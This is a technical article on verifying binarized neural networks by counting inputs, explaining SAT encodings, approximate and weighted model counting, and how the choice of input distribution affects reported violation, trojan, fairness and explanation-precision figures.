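# The choice of input distribution when neural networks are verified by counting

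## How a count of inputs becomes a probability

Neural network verification uses logic and computation to establish whether a trained network has a stated property, for example that a small change to an image never changes its label, or that an applicant's gender never changes a predicted salary. Most verification tools either establish that no input breaks the property or return one that does. For many properties, such an input is almost certain to exist, because training is a statistical procedure and rarely gets every input right. Quantitative verification therefore estimates how many inputs break the property.

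Researchers have developed this kind of counting mainly for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. Such a network can be written exactly as a Boolean formula, a statement built from true-or-false variables. The inputs that violate the property then correspond to solutions of a formula, and existing programs can count those solutions. Dividing the count by the number of possible inputs gives the probability of a violation only if every input is equally likely.

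### A neuron as a threshold on a sum

A binarized neuron takes $n$ bits $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Each bit has a weight $w_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and the neuron has an integer bias $b$. In the definition that Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) use, the output bit $y$ is 1 exactly when

$$w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n + b \ge 0.$$

A small rearrangement removes the negative weights. Since $-x_i = (1 - x_i) - 1$, a weight of $-1$ on a bit does the same work as a weight of $+1$ on its negation, apart from a constant. Write $l_i$ for $x_i$ where the weight is positive and for the negation of $x_i$ where it is negative (a variable or its negation is a *literal*). The condition becomes

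$$y = 1 \iff l_1 + \dots + l_n \ge k,$$

where $k$ is the number of negative weights minus $b$. The neuron holds a vote among its literals and outputs 1 if at least $k$ of them are true.

Trained networks also contain real numbers, mostly from batch normalization, a step that rescales each neuron's sum by constants learned in training, but these do not affect exactness. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a neuron with three inputs that are each $-1$ or $+1$, three weights of $+1$ and a bias of $-2$. With the paper's normalization constants, the neuron outputs 1 when $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \ge -0.87$. If the inputs are recoded as 0 and 1, the condition becomes "at least 1.065 of the three bits are 1". The number of bits that are 1 is a whole number, so 1.065 can be rounded up to 2 without changing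 the output, and the neuron computes the majority of the three bits.

A network is a large set of such conditions that must all hold at once, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. The network's output is the label with the highest score in the last layer, and comparing two scores again means checking a sum against a threshold.

### Clauses and auxiliary variables

Counting programs mostly take formulas in conjunctive normal form, which are lists of clauses that must all hold. A *clause* is a list of literals, at least one of which must be true. A *solution* gives every variable a truth value so that every clause holds.

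Thresholds translate badly into clauses if one does it directly. "At least $k$ of $n$ literals are true" means that every group of $n-k+1$ literals contains a true one, which takes one clause per group. With 100 literals and a threshold of 50 that is roughly $10^{29}$ clauses. The way out is to introduce auxiliary variables for intermediate results. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, gave what they describe as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep network, and they used a *sequential counter* for this step. Its auxiliary variable $r_{i,j}$ is true when at least $j$ of the first $i$ literals are true, so each one follows from its predecessors:

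$$r_{i,j} \iff (l_i \wedge r_{i-1,j-1}) \vee r_{i-1,j}.$$

In words, at least $j$ of the first $i$ literals are true if at least $j$ of the first $i-1$ are true, or if literal $i$ is true and at least $j-1$ of the first $i-1$ are true. For the majority neuron this takes six auxiliary variables, and $r_{3,2}$ is the output. Each equivalence becomes a few clauses; for example, "$r_{2,1}$ if and only if $x_2$ or $r_{1,1}$" needs three.

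The formulas still grow large. Yang and colleagues note that encoding a network of a few hundred neurons can take millions of variables and clauses, and the largest formulas that Baluta and colleagues handled had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses. At most about 100 of those variables were input bits.

### Why the count runs over the input bits only

Auxiliary variables can distort a count of solutions, though they are harmless when the task is to find just one. Baluta and colleagues illustrate this with the condition $x_1 + x_3 \ge 2$, which only the input $x_1 = x_3 = 1$ satisfies. They encode thresholds with sorting circuits. For two bits, the circuit is a comparator that outputs the larger bit as $y_1$ and the smaller as $y_2$, and the formula requires $y_2$ to be true. A compact encoding leaves $y_1$ free because nothing depends on it, so the formula has two solutions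 where the condition has one. Each additional free variable can double the count again.

The remedy is to count solutions over a *sampling set*, also called the projection set, which is a chosen subset $S$ of the variables. Here $S$ consists of the input bits, and two solutions that agree on $S$ count as one. Recent work on counting, such as *CSB* (2026), calls this projected model counting; ordinary counting is the special case in which $S$ contains every variable. For the projected count to equal the true number of inputs, the encoding must meet two requirements, which Baluta and colleagues together call *equi-witnessability*. Every input that satisfies the original condition must extend to at least one solution of the encoded formula, and every solution of the encoded formula, restricted to the input bits, must satisfy the original condition. They prove that joining such encodings with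 "and" preserves the property, provided the pieces share only the original variables. They can therefore encode a network neuron by neuron and still get a correct count.

Exact counting is infeasible for most networks. Baluta and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary Boolean formula, so they estimate the count instead.

The estimate comes from random parity constraints. An XOR constraint picks out some variables and fixes whether an odd or an even number of them is true. The counter draws a random subset of the sampling set and a random parity; any given solution then satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2, and for any two solutions these events are independent. Each constraint keeps about half of the solutions, and after $m$ of them about $1/2^m$ of the original number survive. The counter adds constraints until the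 survivors fall below a threshold, lists them one by one with a SAT solver (a program that finds a solution or proves that there is none), and multiplies their number by $2^m$. A single round can go wrong by bad luck, so the counter repeats the procedure and returns the median. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2013), in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter*, introduced this algorithm under the name ApproxMC, and Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, later checked the proof of its guarantee by machine. If $N$ is the true projected count, the returned value $c$ satisfies

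$$\Pr\left[\frac{N}{1+\varepsilon} \le c \le (1+\varepsilon)N\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

This is an *(ε, δ) estimate*, which means that it is within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. The user chooses both parameters, and a more precise estimate takes longer to compute. Tan and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of about 72 solutions at $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and about 1,300 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

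The error is relative, which is the main argument for counting over plain random testing. If one input in $2^{60}$ breaks the property, a tester who draws inputs uniformly will need around $2^{60}$ draws to see a single failure, while the XOR method gives the same relative precision as it would for one input in ten. The guarantee is less useful for large fractions. At $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the estimate for a true fraction of 0.6 can exceed 1 and still satisfy the guarantee.

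### From the count to a probability

Suppose the network has $n$ input bits, so that there are $2^n$ possible inputs. The *violation set* $V$ contains the inputs on which the network breaks the property, and the *violation fraction* is $|V|/2^n$. Now let $D$ be any probability distribution over inputs, with $D(x)$ the probability of input $x$. The probability of a violation under $D$ is

$$D(V) = \sum_{x \in V} D(x).$$

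If $D$ is uniform, every term equals $1/2^n$ and the sum is the violation fraction. Dividing an (ε, δ) estimate of $|V|$ by the constant $2^n$ doesn't change its relative error, so the result is an (ε, δ) estimate of the uniform probability. Under any other distribution, the terms differ in size, so the count alone doesn't determine their sum.

Weighted model counting is a counting problem that matches the general case. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) defines it by giving each variable $x_i$ a weight $w(x_i)$ between 0 and 1 for being true and $1 - w(x_i)$ for being false. The weight of an assignment is the product of these numbers, and the weighted count is the sum of the weights of all solutions. If the variables are independent input bits, and bit $i$ is 1 with probability $w(x_i)$, the weight of an input is its probability. Setting every weight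 to 1/2 gives back $|V|/2^n$.

Often the interest lies in a part of the input space only. For a region $R$ with positive probability, the probability of a violation given that the input falls in $R$ is

$$\frac{D(V \cap R)}{D(R)},$$

which under the uniform distribution is $|V \cap R| / |R|$. A common choice of $R$ is a Hamming ball, the set of inputs that differ from a given input in at most $k$ bits. A Hamming shell holds those that differ in exactly $k$, of which there are $\binom{n}{k}$. To count inside a region, one adds clauses that describe it to the formula. For balls and shells the denominator is a textbook number. If the region has no such formula and the user must estimate $|R|$ as well, the two errors can compound, and the ratio is only good to within a factor $(1+\varepsilon)^2$.

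### A majority vote over three bits

The majority neuron above is small enough to do all of this by hand. We use the property that its output equals the first bit, $x_1$.

| Input $x_1x_2x_3$ | Output (majority) | Output equals $x_1$? |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | yes |
| 001 | 0 | yes |
| 010 | 0 | yes |
| 011 | 1 | **no** |
| 100 | 0 | **no** |
| 101 | 1 | yes |
| 110 | 1 | yes |
| 111 | 1 | yes |

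The property fails when the other two bits both differ from $x_1$. So $V = \{011, 100\}$, and the violation fraction is 2/8, or 25 percent.

Conditioning on a subset of the inputs changes this number, even when all inputs stay equally likely. The property fails on two of the four inputs with $x_2 = x_3$ and on none of the four with $x_2 \ne x_3$. It also fails on one of the three inputs that are one bit-flip away from 000 (001, 010 and 100), but on none of those one bit-flip away from 011.

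For a general distribution $D$, the probability of a violation is $D(V) = D(011) + D(100)$. This is 0 if the neuron only receives 000 and 111, and 1 if it only receives 011 and 100, although the network, the property and the count of two violating inputs are the same in both cases.

### What NPAQ counts

Baluta and colleagues built a tool on these ideas called NPAQ (Neural Property Approximate Quantifier). They point out that dividing their count by the size of the input space gives a probability, and that this "implicitly assumes a uniform distribution over all random variables". They add that their framework would extend to weighted counting, in which a user specifies a distribution by giving different inputs different weights, but they leave that extension to future work.

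Baluta and colleagues use NPAQ for three kinds of query. For robustness, NPAQ starts from an image that the network has labelled and counts the images within $k$ flipped pixels that get a different label. The trojan query concerns networks that an attacker has trained to output a chosen label whenever a trigger, a fixed pattern of pixels, appears in the image. NPAQ counts the images with the trigger that get the attacker's label, and Baluta and colleagues compare the result with the attack's success on test images. For fairness, the formula contains two copies of the network, which receive the same personal record except for one sensitive attribute, such as gender. NPAQ counts how often the two predictions agree and how often they differ in each direction. A high count is therefore undesirable in the robustness query but desirable in the fairness query about agreement, where $V$ is the set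 of inputs not counted.

The image networks were trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which Baluta and colleagues shrank to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels, so each input has 100 bits. The trojan query leaves 96 of these bits free, which gives $2^{96}$ possible images. The robustness query covers far fewer. The shell of images with exactly five flipped pixels holds about $7.5 \times 10^7$ images, and the percentages for three, four and five flips are fractions of such shells. Each percentage is a conditional probability in the sense above, with every choice of $k$ pixels to flip equally likely.

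The fairness networks use census records from the UCI Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Their input has 66 bits, which allow up to $2^{66}$ records. The coding of these records shows how much "uniform" can depend on a designer's choices. Race has five categories but takes three bits, which allow eight values, so Baluta and colleagues add a constraint that rules out the three meaningless ones. Under the uniform distribution, each remaining category has a probability of one fifth, whatever its share of the population.

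The main experiments use $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$, which give a loose guarantee. A true fraction of 10 percent may be estimated at anywhere from 5.6 to 18 percent, and in up to one run in five the estimate may fall outside that range. In practice the estimates look better than the bound. Baluta and colleagues recomputed three fairness counts with $\varepsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.8, and the results for the same formula differed by about 10 percent at most, although $\varepsilon = 0.1$ took about 16 times as long as $\varepsilon = 0.8$. Three formulas from one architecture are limited evidence, but the fairness results contain a second hint that the estimates are accurate. The three possible outcomes for a pair of predictions should add up to 100 percent, and the sum furthest from 100 in the published table is 103.

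With a limit of 24 hours per formula, NPAQ solved 97.1 percent of 1,056 formulas, for networks of up to about 51,000 parameters. Yang and colleagues later built a faster counter that works directly on the neurons' thresholds, without the auxiliary variables of a clause encoding. It solved 868 of the 960 robustness formulas within 5,000 seconds each, while ApproxMC on clauses solved 770. They kept the same defaults for $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and their guarantee still covers the unweighted number of solutions, with every input counting equally.

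## How far uniformly drawn inputs lie from real ones

NPAQ's trojan and fairness counts cover every bit pattern the input format allows, but hardly any of these patterns resemble the inputs a network receives in use. A short calculation for the 10 × 10 digit images shows how rare realistic images are under the uniform distribution. Three studies have also compared a count over the whole input space with a figure based on a dataset, and all found large gaps.

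### Distances between 100-pixel images

Drawing 100 black-and-white pixels uniformly amounts to flipping 100 fair coins. The number of lit pixels has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \cdot \tfrac14} = 5$, so about 96 percent of draws have between 40 and 60 lit pixels. Neighbouring pixels agree only half the time, so a typical draw looks like television static, whereas the lit pixels in a pen stroke sit next to each other.

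The same arithmetic gives the distance to a real digit. Fix any image. Each pixel of a uniform draw differs from the corresponding fixed pixel with probability 1/2, so the number of differing pixels again has mean 50 and standard deviation 5. This holds for every fixed image, including every digit in the training set. The number of images within 20 flips of a given one is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{20} \binom{100}{i} \approx 7.1 \times 10^{20},$$

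out of $2^{100} \approx 1.27 \times 10^{30}$, which is a share of about $5.6 \times 10^{-10}$. MNIST has 60,000 training images. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*), so the chance that a uniform draw lies within 20 flips of any training image is at most

$$60{,}000 \times 5.6 \times 10^{-10} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-5},$$

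or about 3 in 100,000.

Twenty flips is a generous radius, since it changes a fifth of the image. The bound depends heavily on the radius. It is 1.7 percent at 25 flips, and at 30 it exceeds 1 and is useless. The number of reference images matters much less. Many real digits are not in the training set, but the 20-flip bound would reach 1 only with about 1.8 billion reference images.

All images within 20 flips of a training digit contribute at most 0.0033 percentage points to a violation fraction over the whole space. An estimate with a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.8$ would therefore rarely show whether a network fails on all of them or none. Bounds that link the violation fraction to the failure rate in use require a limit on how much more likely real inputs are in use than under the uniform distribution. NPAQ's robustness counts largely avoid this problem because each covers only images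 within five pixel flips of a test image.

In the Adult census data, sex, marital status and family role are separate attributes, so drawing each one independently makes about half of the husbands women and many of them unmarried. Baluta and colleagues still describe their fairness results as percentages of individuals, although they are percentages of possible records. Depending on the network and the sensitive attribute, the two predictions agreed on between 72.5 and 89.2 percent of those records. The rate among people who appear in a census could be higher or lower.

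### Trojaned digit classifiers

Baluta and colleagues compared NPAQ's trojan counts with the attack's success on test images for 20 networks, covering four architectures with five target digits each. ARCH1 had one hidden layer of 100 neurons, ARCH2 had two of 50 and 20, ARCH3 had two of 100 and 50, and ARCH4 had three of 200, 100 and 100.

To build a trigger, they picked internal neurons at random and used gradient descent to find a pixel pattern that maximised those neurons' outputs. With 10,000 clean images available, they then retrained the network to give the target label to triggered images and the correct label to clean ones. They saved each network after 1, 10 and 30 epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 60 formulas. NPAQ solved 55 of them within 24 hours and timed out on the other five, all from ARCH4.

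In each cell below, the first number is NPAQ's estimate of the percentage of all $2^{96}$ triggered images that get the target label, and the second is the percentage of triggered test images that get it.

| Network | Target | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH1 | 0 | 39.06 / 50.75 | 13.67 / 72.90 | 5.76 / 68.47 |
| ARCH1 | 1 | 42.97 / 43.49 | 70.31 / 74.20 | 42.97 / 67.63 |
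| ARCH1 | 4 | 9.77 / 66.80 | 19.14 / 83.18 | 2.69 / 69.99 |
| ARCH1 | 5 | 27.73 / 58.35 | 25.78 / 53.30 | 7.42 / 39.77 |
| ARCH1 | 9 | 2.29 / 53.67 | 12.11 / 61.85 | 0.19 / 77.70 |
| ARCH2 | 0 | 1.51 / 27.98 | 1.46 / 48.30 | 9.38 / 59.36 |
| ARCH2 | 1 | 2.34 / 30.37 | 13.28 / 40.57 | 8.59 / 51.40 |
| ARCH2 | 4 | 1.07 / 38.54 | 0.21 / 27.41 | 0.59 / 37.45 |
| ARCH2 | 5 | 28.91 / 26.66 | 12.70 / 50.24 | 9.38 / 54.90 |
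| ARCH2 | 9 | 0.15 / 36.39 | 0.38 / 41.81 | 0.44 / 42.99 |
| ARCH3 | 0 | 18.36 / 26.91 | 25.00 / 71.85 | 8.40 / 76.30 |
| ARCH3 | 1 | 4.79 / 15.23 | 34.38 / 50.57 | 21.48 / 60.33 |
| ARCH3 | 4 | 7.81 / 33.89 | 11.33 / 67.30 | 4.79 / 62.77 |
| ARCH3 | 5 | 26.56 / 63.11 | 19.92 / 71.92 | 18.75 / 79.23 |
| ARCH3 | 9 | 6.84 / 26.51 | 3.32 / 29.12 | 1.15 / 46.51 |
| ARCH4 | 0 | timeout / 10.40 | 3.32 / 36.89 | 4.88 / 60.14 |
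| ARCH4 | 1 | timeout / 8.57 | timeout / 54.39 | 0.87 / 78.10 |
| ARCH4 | 4 | timeout / 9.95 | 1.44 / 62.46 | 0.82 / 82.47 |
| ARCH4 | 5 | 19.92 / 8.83 | 13.67 / 8.44 | 25.39 / 11.96 |
| ARCH4 | 9 | timeout / 19.64 | 7.03 / 58.39 | 1.44 / 74.83 |

The widest gap is for ARCH1 with target 9 at epoch 30, where the attack works on 77.70 percent of triggered test images but 0.19 percent of all triggered images, a factor of about 400. The success rate is lower over all triggered images than over the test images in 51 of the 55 solved cases. It is higher in the other four, which all have target 5. The largest reversal is for ARCH4 at epoch 30, where the attack works on 25.39 percent of all triggered images and 11.96 percent of triggered test images.

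Estimation error explains little of this. In 47 of the 55 cases, the two numbers differ by more than the factor of 1.8 that the guarantee allows. A few of the 47 could be bad estimates, but estimation error could not plausibly produce a factor of 400. The two percentages describe the same network on different populations of images.

The counts may mostly reflect which label a network gives to random noise. The shares of the ten labels among all triggered images add up to 100 percent, so the average share is 10 percent whether or not the trigger has any effect. At epoch 30 the target label's share averages 8.8 percent over the 20 networks, while the attack succeeds on 60 percent of triggered test images. A count for the same network without the trigger would help separate the trigger's effect from the labels the network gives to noise anyway, but the published results don't include one.

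More training also widened the gap between the trigger's success rate on test images and its success rate on all triggered images. For the 15 networks of the three smaller architectures, where every count finished, the average rate on test images rose from 40 percent at epoch 1 to 56 and then 60 percent. The average rate on all triggered images rose from 15 percent to 18 and then fell to 9. The networks were retrained on real digits with a stamp on them, and the steady improvement on such images did not carry over to triggered images in general.

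*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), a paper on counting violations in ordinary neural networks, lists ranking models by safety as one use of the counts. In the trojan study, the epoch with the highest count also had the highest test success for only 10 of the 20 networks. Picking one of the three epochs at random would match for about 7.

The guarantee allows each estimate to be off by a factor of up to 1.8, so it establishes which of two true shares is larger only if their estimates differ by a factor of more than $1.8^2 = 3.24$. Only three of the ten disagreements, all with target 9, differ by that much. Most of the other seven are probably real too, because the counter is usually far more accurate than guaranteed.

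### Decision trees on small graphs

Digit images have no formula for the correct label, so nobody can count a classifier's mistakes over all of them. In *A Study of the Learnability of Relational Properties*, Usman, Wang and colleagues (2019) chose tasks that have such a formula. Each input is a graph with a few vertices, encoded as one bit for each ordered pair of vertices, so six vertices give 36 bits. The task is to decide whether the edges form a particular kind of relation, such as a partial order or an equivalence relation. Their method, MCML (Model Counting meets Machine Learning), combines the formula for the correct label with a formula for a trained decision tree and counts the true and false positives and negatives.

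For each of 16 properties, they used Alloy, a software design language with a built-in solver, to list the graphs that have the property. They added an equal number of random bit patterns that lack it, trained a decision tree on 10 percent of this dataset and tested it on the rest. By default, Alloy leaves out many graphs that differ from a listed one only in how the vertices are numbered. This *symmetry breaking* cuts the number of partial orders listed on six vertices from 8,321,472 to 82,359.

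On the test set, the tree for partial orders had a precision of 0.9936, meaning that 99.36 percent of the graphs it labelled as partial orders were correctly labelled. Its precision was only 0.0059 when counted over all graphs that satisfy the symmetry-breaking constraints. Accuracy fell much less, from 0.9963 to 0.9675. Test precision was at least 0.98 for every property, but counted precision was around zero for 12 of the 15 properties whose counts finished. Only the trees for reflexive and irreflexive relations stayed perfect, and those properties depend solely on the diagonal of the matrix.

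Most of this collapse follows from the share of positive cases. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs has the property, and the tree recognises a share $r$ of these (its recall) and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

On the balanced test set $\pi$ is 1/2, and the reported precision and recall imply that $f$ is about 0.64 percent. Among all $2^{36}$ graphs, only about one in 8,300 is a partial order. Usman and colleagues also evaluated the same tree on this full space, without the symmetry constraints, and found a recall of 0.3435. With that recall and $f$ still at 0.64 percent, the formula gives a precision of about 0.0065, compared with the counted value of 0.0068. So the tree wrongly accepts random graphs about as often as its test scores imply, and its precision is low because nearly all graphs are negatives.

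The tree recognised 99.9 percent of the partial orders in the test set but only 34 percent of all partial orders, because the dataset left out most of the possible vertex numberings. Anyone who numbered the vertices differently would run into this failure. When Usman and colleagues trained trees on data that included the renumbered graphs, recall over all partial orders rose to 99.92 percent.

Another experiment varied the ratio of valid to invalid graphs in the training data for antisymmetric relations. The counted precision was 0.19 at 99:1, 0.46 at 1:1 and 0.97 at 1:99, which the paper gives as the true ratio in the whole space. Precision on the test set stayed between 0.97 and 1.00. Changing the ratio changes the tree as well as the data, but the gap between the two measures closes once the dataset resembles the space that the counter covers.

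Counting error is too small to explain the difference between 0.99 and 0.006. The paper gives both an ApproxMC estimate and an exact count for 28 sets of graphs, and 27 of the estimates are within about 12 percent of the exact count. The estimate for the other set, irreflexive relations without symmetry breaking, is 2.6 times the exact value of 1,048,576, which is still too small an error to produce that difference.

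Two years later, *QuantifyML* (Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2021) extended the method to neural networks. It limited the comparison to graphs with four vertices, because the counters couldn't handle neural networks with more than 16 inputs. In one case, recall was 1.0 on the test set but 0.0625 over the whole input space. Graphs of this size have only 65,536 possible inputs, so anyone could confirm such a gap by running the model on all of them.

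### Counting how often an explanation holds

Counting has also served as a check on explanations. Anchor, a program that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced, explains a single prediction with a short rule. If the rule is "white and male", for example, the claim is that the model makes the same prediction for nearly everyone who is white and male, whatever their other attributes. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a rule $A$ that $x$ satisfies, the precision of the rule is

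$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\left[f(z) = f(x)\right],$$

where $D(\cdot \mid A)$ is a distribution over inputs that satisfy the rule. Anchor draws samples from it and looks for a rule whose precision is at least a chosen level with high probability.

In 2019, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues recomputed this precision for binarized networks in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They trained networks with three internal blocks of about 25 neurons per layer on three datasets: Adult, Lending Club loans, and records of people released from North Carolina prisons, used to predict reoffending. They ran Anchor on 300 test inputs from each dataset with a required precision of 0.95. For each rule Anchor produced, they used ApproxMC to estimate how many inputs satisfied the rule and how many of those got the same prediction as the test input.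 The counted precision was the second number divided by the first.

Anchor's precision estimates averaged above 0.99. The precision found by counting differed from these estimates by an average of 0.13 for the lending data, 0.25 for the reoffending data and 0.34 for Adult. The gap for Adult implies a counted precision of around 0.65. Narodytska and colleagues concluded that Anchor's estimates for several datasets are unrealistically high.

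Under that conclusion, Anchor's estimates are at fault, but the two methods used different distributions. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues take $D$ from a validation dataset. They fix the attributes in the rule and copy all the others from a single real row, so those others keep a combination that occurs in the data. Narodytska and colleagues count every combination equally. They justify this for Adult by saying that "any combination of features is a plausible sample", but the example they refer to describes a married male husband, and the count gives equal weight to an unmarried female husband.

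Most of the 0.34 gap must come from the change of distribution, because estimation error is likely to be much smaller. The formal guarantee for a ratio of two counts is again only a factor of 3.24, which would allow a counted precision of 0.65 when the true value is 1. But Narodytska and colleagues cite an observed error of 0.037 from earlier work and report something similar for ratios in their own preliminary runs, which would shift 0.65 by about 0.05. Anchor's sampling procedure is designed to make a true precision below 0.95 unlikely, at least under its own distribution. Testing whether Anchor misjudges precision would require holding $D$ fixed and comparing the two methods on it.

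A second experiment fits this explanation. Narodytska and colleagues restricted the count to inputs that differ from the original record in at most half of the attributes outside the rule. The average gap fell to 0.20 for Adult and 0.08 for lending, but only to 0.21 for the reoffending data. Even this restricted set can consist mostly of inputs far from the record. With ten attributes outside the rule and five values for each, 81 percent of the inputs in the set differ from the record in five attributes.

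Narodytska and colleagues note that plain sampling would have been very efficient for the unrestricted result, and that they used a counter so that the method would also work with constraints on the inputs.

### Failures outside the test set, or noise

The researchers who ran these counts interpret the gaps as failures that test sets miss. Baluta and colleagues describe the trojan study as measuring how well an attack works outside the test distribution. Usman, Wang and colleagues write that ordinary test scores give a "false sense of confidence" and expect many false positives when people use the trees on other data. The *QuantifyML* paper adds that test data may not represent the problem at all. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* makes the strongest claim, treating the number of violations divided by the size of the input space as an estimate of the probability of an unsafe action.

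The opposing view is that most of the counted inputs will never occur. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) argue that verifying a property over the whole input space means checking meaningless inputs, which often produces spurious errors. Their example is a digit classifier that should be confident whenever it answers 0 or 9. When they searched for violations with an ordinary verifier, it returned images of noise. They then trained a second network to model the distribution of digits and limited the search to the most probable region of that distribution. The verifier then returned counterexamples from within the data distribution, which reveal more about the classifier's weaknesses in use.

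This concern also arises outside counting. The review *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes several methods that use a learned model of the data to keep testing or verification within meaningful regions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls the distance between formal specifications and real distribution shifts a crucial open challenge.

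Defenders of counting over the whole input space can fairly reply that datasets may be flawed too. Abu Zaid and colleagues concede that checking properties only around known examples makes the results depend on the quality of the dataset, and the renumbered partial orders are an example of what a dataset can miss. An attacker may also be free to submit random noise.

But the uniform distribution poorly represents the inputs that the test set missed. Suppose a digit classifier fails on a style of handwriting that was absent from the training data. Images in that style make up a vanishing share of the cube, for the same reason that the training images do, so errors on them would barely change a count over the whole space. The MCML count detected the renumbered graphs only because recall is computed over the partial orders alone, which excludes the other 99.99 percent of the space from the denominator.

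It also matters whether the property makes sense on every input. Any graph either is a partial order or is not, so a wrong answer on a random graph is a real error, even if few users will encounter it. An image of static has no correct digit, so a classifier that labels it 9 with low confidence is arguably behaving well. The property in the VeriFlow example still counts this as a violation.

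## WeightMC: hashing-based counting when inputs carry weights

If the uniform distribution misrepresents the inputs that a network receives, the obvious fix is to weight each input by its probability. *Distribution-Aware Sampling and Weighted Model Counting for SAT* (Chakraborty, Meel and colleagues, 2014) introduced an algorithm for this, WeightMC, five years before NPAQ. WeightMC adapts ApproxMC to weighted solutions and keeps its random XOR constraints, ordinary SAT solver and (ε, δ) guarantee. But its running time grows in proportion to the ratio between the largest and smallest weights, which can be extremely large for a network's input bits.

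### One round, step by step

WeightMC takes a formula, a sampling set, ε and δ, and a weight function $w$ that gives every solution a number above 0 and at most 1. It treats $w$ as a black box and evaluates it only on solutions the SAT solver has found. The weights therefore don't have to be products of literal weights, and a user could choose a model where neighbouring pixels tend to have the same value. If $w(x)$ is the probability of input $x$, the weighted count $w(V)$ is the probability of a violation.

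ApproxMC divides the solutions into smaller and smaller cells until a cell holds few enough to list. WeightMC instead stops when the total weight in a cell is small enough. It measures weight in units of $w_{\max}$, the weight of the heaviest solution, so each solution has a scaled weight $w(x)/w_{\max}$ of at most 1.

1. The SAT solver lists solutions of the whole formula one by one while the algorithm adds up their scaled weights. It stops when the sum exceeds a limit, the *pivot*. If the solutions run out first, the sum is exact and the round ends there.
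2. Otherwise the algorithm draws a random XOR constraint over the sampling set and lists the solutions in the resulting cell in the same way. If the cell is empty or still exceeds the pivot, the algorithm draws a fresh set with one more constraint.
3. Once a non-empty cell stays within the pivot after $i$ constraints, the algorithm multiplies the cell's weight by $2^i$, the number of cells.

A round that uses up all $n$ constraints without finding such a cell returns nothing. After a fixed number of rounds, WeightMC returns the median of the values it has. (The printed pseudocode multiplies by $2^{i-1}$, but the proof uses $2^i$, and $i$ constraints do produce $2^i$ cells.)

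Two formulas set the pivot and the number of rounds $t$:

$$\text{pivot} = 2\left\lceil e^{3/2}\left(1+\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\right\rceil, \qquad t = \left\lceil 35 \log_2 \tfrac{3}{\delta}\right\rceil.$$

At NPAQ's settings of $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the bracketed expression in the first formula is $4.48 \times 2.25^2 \approx 22.7$, which rounds up to 23 and gives a pivot of 46. The second formula gives $35 \times 3.91 \approx 136.7$, so the algorithm runs 137 rounds.

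The 22.7 comes from a variance calculation. Let $\mu$ be the expected scaled weight of a cell. Any two solutions land in the cell independently, so the variance of the cell's weight is at most the sum of the squared scaled weights divided by $2^i$. No scaled weight exceeds 1, so squaring doesn't increase it, and the variance is at most $\mu$. The estimate is good enough if the cell's weight is within $\beta\mu$ of its mean, with $\beta = \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance that a random quantity is far from its mean, and here it implies that the chance of a larger deviation is at most $1/(\beta^2\mu)$. For $\mu = 22.7$ that is $e^{-3/2}$, or about 22 percent. The pivot is roughly twice this $\mu$, so a cell with expected weight $\mu$ seldom exceeds it.

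A round succeeds if it finds a suitable cell and the cell's weight is close to its mean. Chakraborty and colleagues show that this happens with probability at least $(1-e^{-3/2})^2 \approx 0.60$. The median can be wrong only if about half of the rounds fail. The formula for $t$ gives more rounds than necessary here. A direct binomial calculation gives an error probability of about 1 percent for 137 rounds, and 17 rounds would be enough to bring it below 20 percent.

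For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the returned value is therefore an (ε, δ) estimate of $w(V)$. The theorem also requires the user to supply a number $r$ at least as large as the tilt.

### Tilt

The *tilt* is the largest weight of a solution divided by the smallest:

$$\rho = \frac{\max_{x \in V} w(x)}{\min_{x \in V} w(x)}.$$

For the majority neuron above, suppose each bit is 1 with probability 2/3. The two violating inputs, 011 and 100, have weights 4/27 and 2/27, so the probability of a violation is 6/27, or 22 percent. The tilt depends only on the inputs in $V$, and here it is 2. Without knowing $V$, we could only conclude from the literal weights that the tilt is at most $(2/3)^3/(1/3)^3 = 8$.

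Without a limit on the tilt, the median estimate can be far too low. As an extreme case, suppose the violation set contains one input with probability 0.9 and a million inputs that share the remaining 0.1 equally. Fifteen XOR constraints make 32,768 cells with about 30 of the light inputs in each, and only one cell contains the heavy input. Almost every round picks a cell without it and, after scaling up, returns about 0.1. About one round in 32,768 picks the cell with the heavy input and returns about 29,500. The average over many rounds would be right, but the median is about 0.1 when the true value is 1.

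Scaling by the heaviest weight prevents this error. In units of the heavy input, the whole violation set weighs only $1/0.9 \approx 1.1$, far below the pivot of 46, so WeightMC never cuts the set and instead lists all 1,000,001 solutions. A large tilt therefore increases running time but doesn't reduce accuracy, unless the user sets $r$ too low. In that case, the algorithm cuts too early and can return the wrong median of 0.1.

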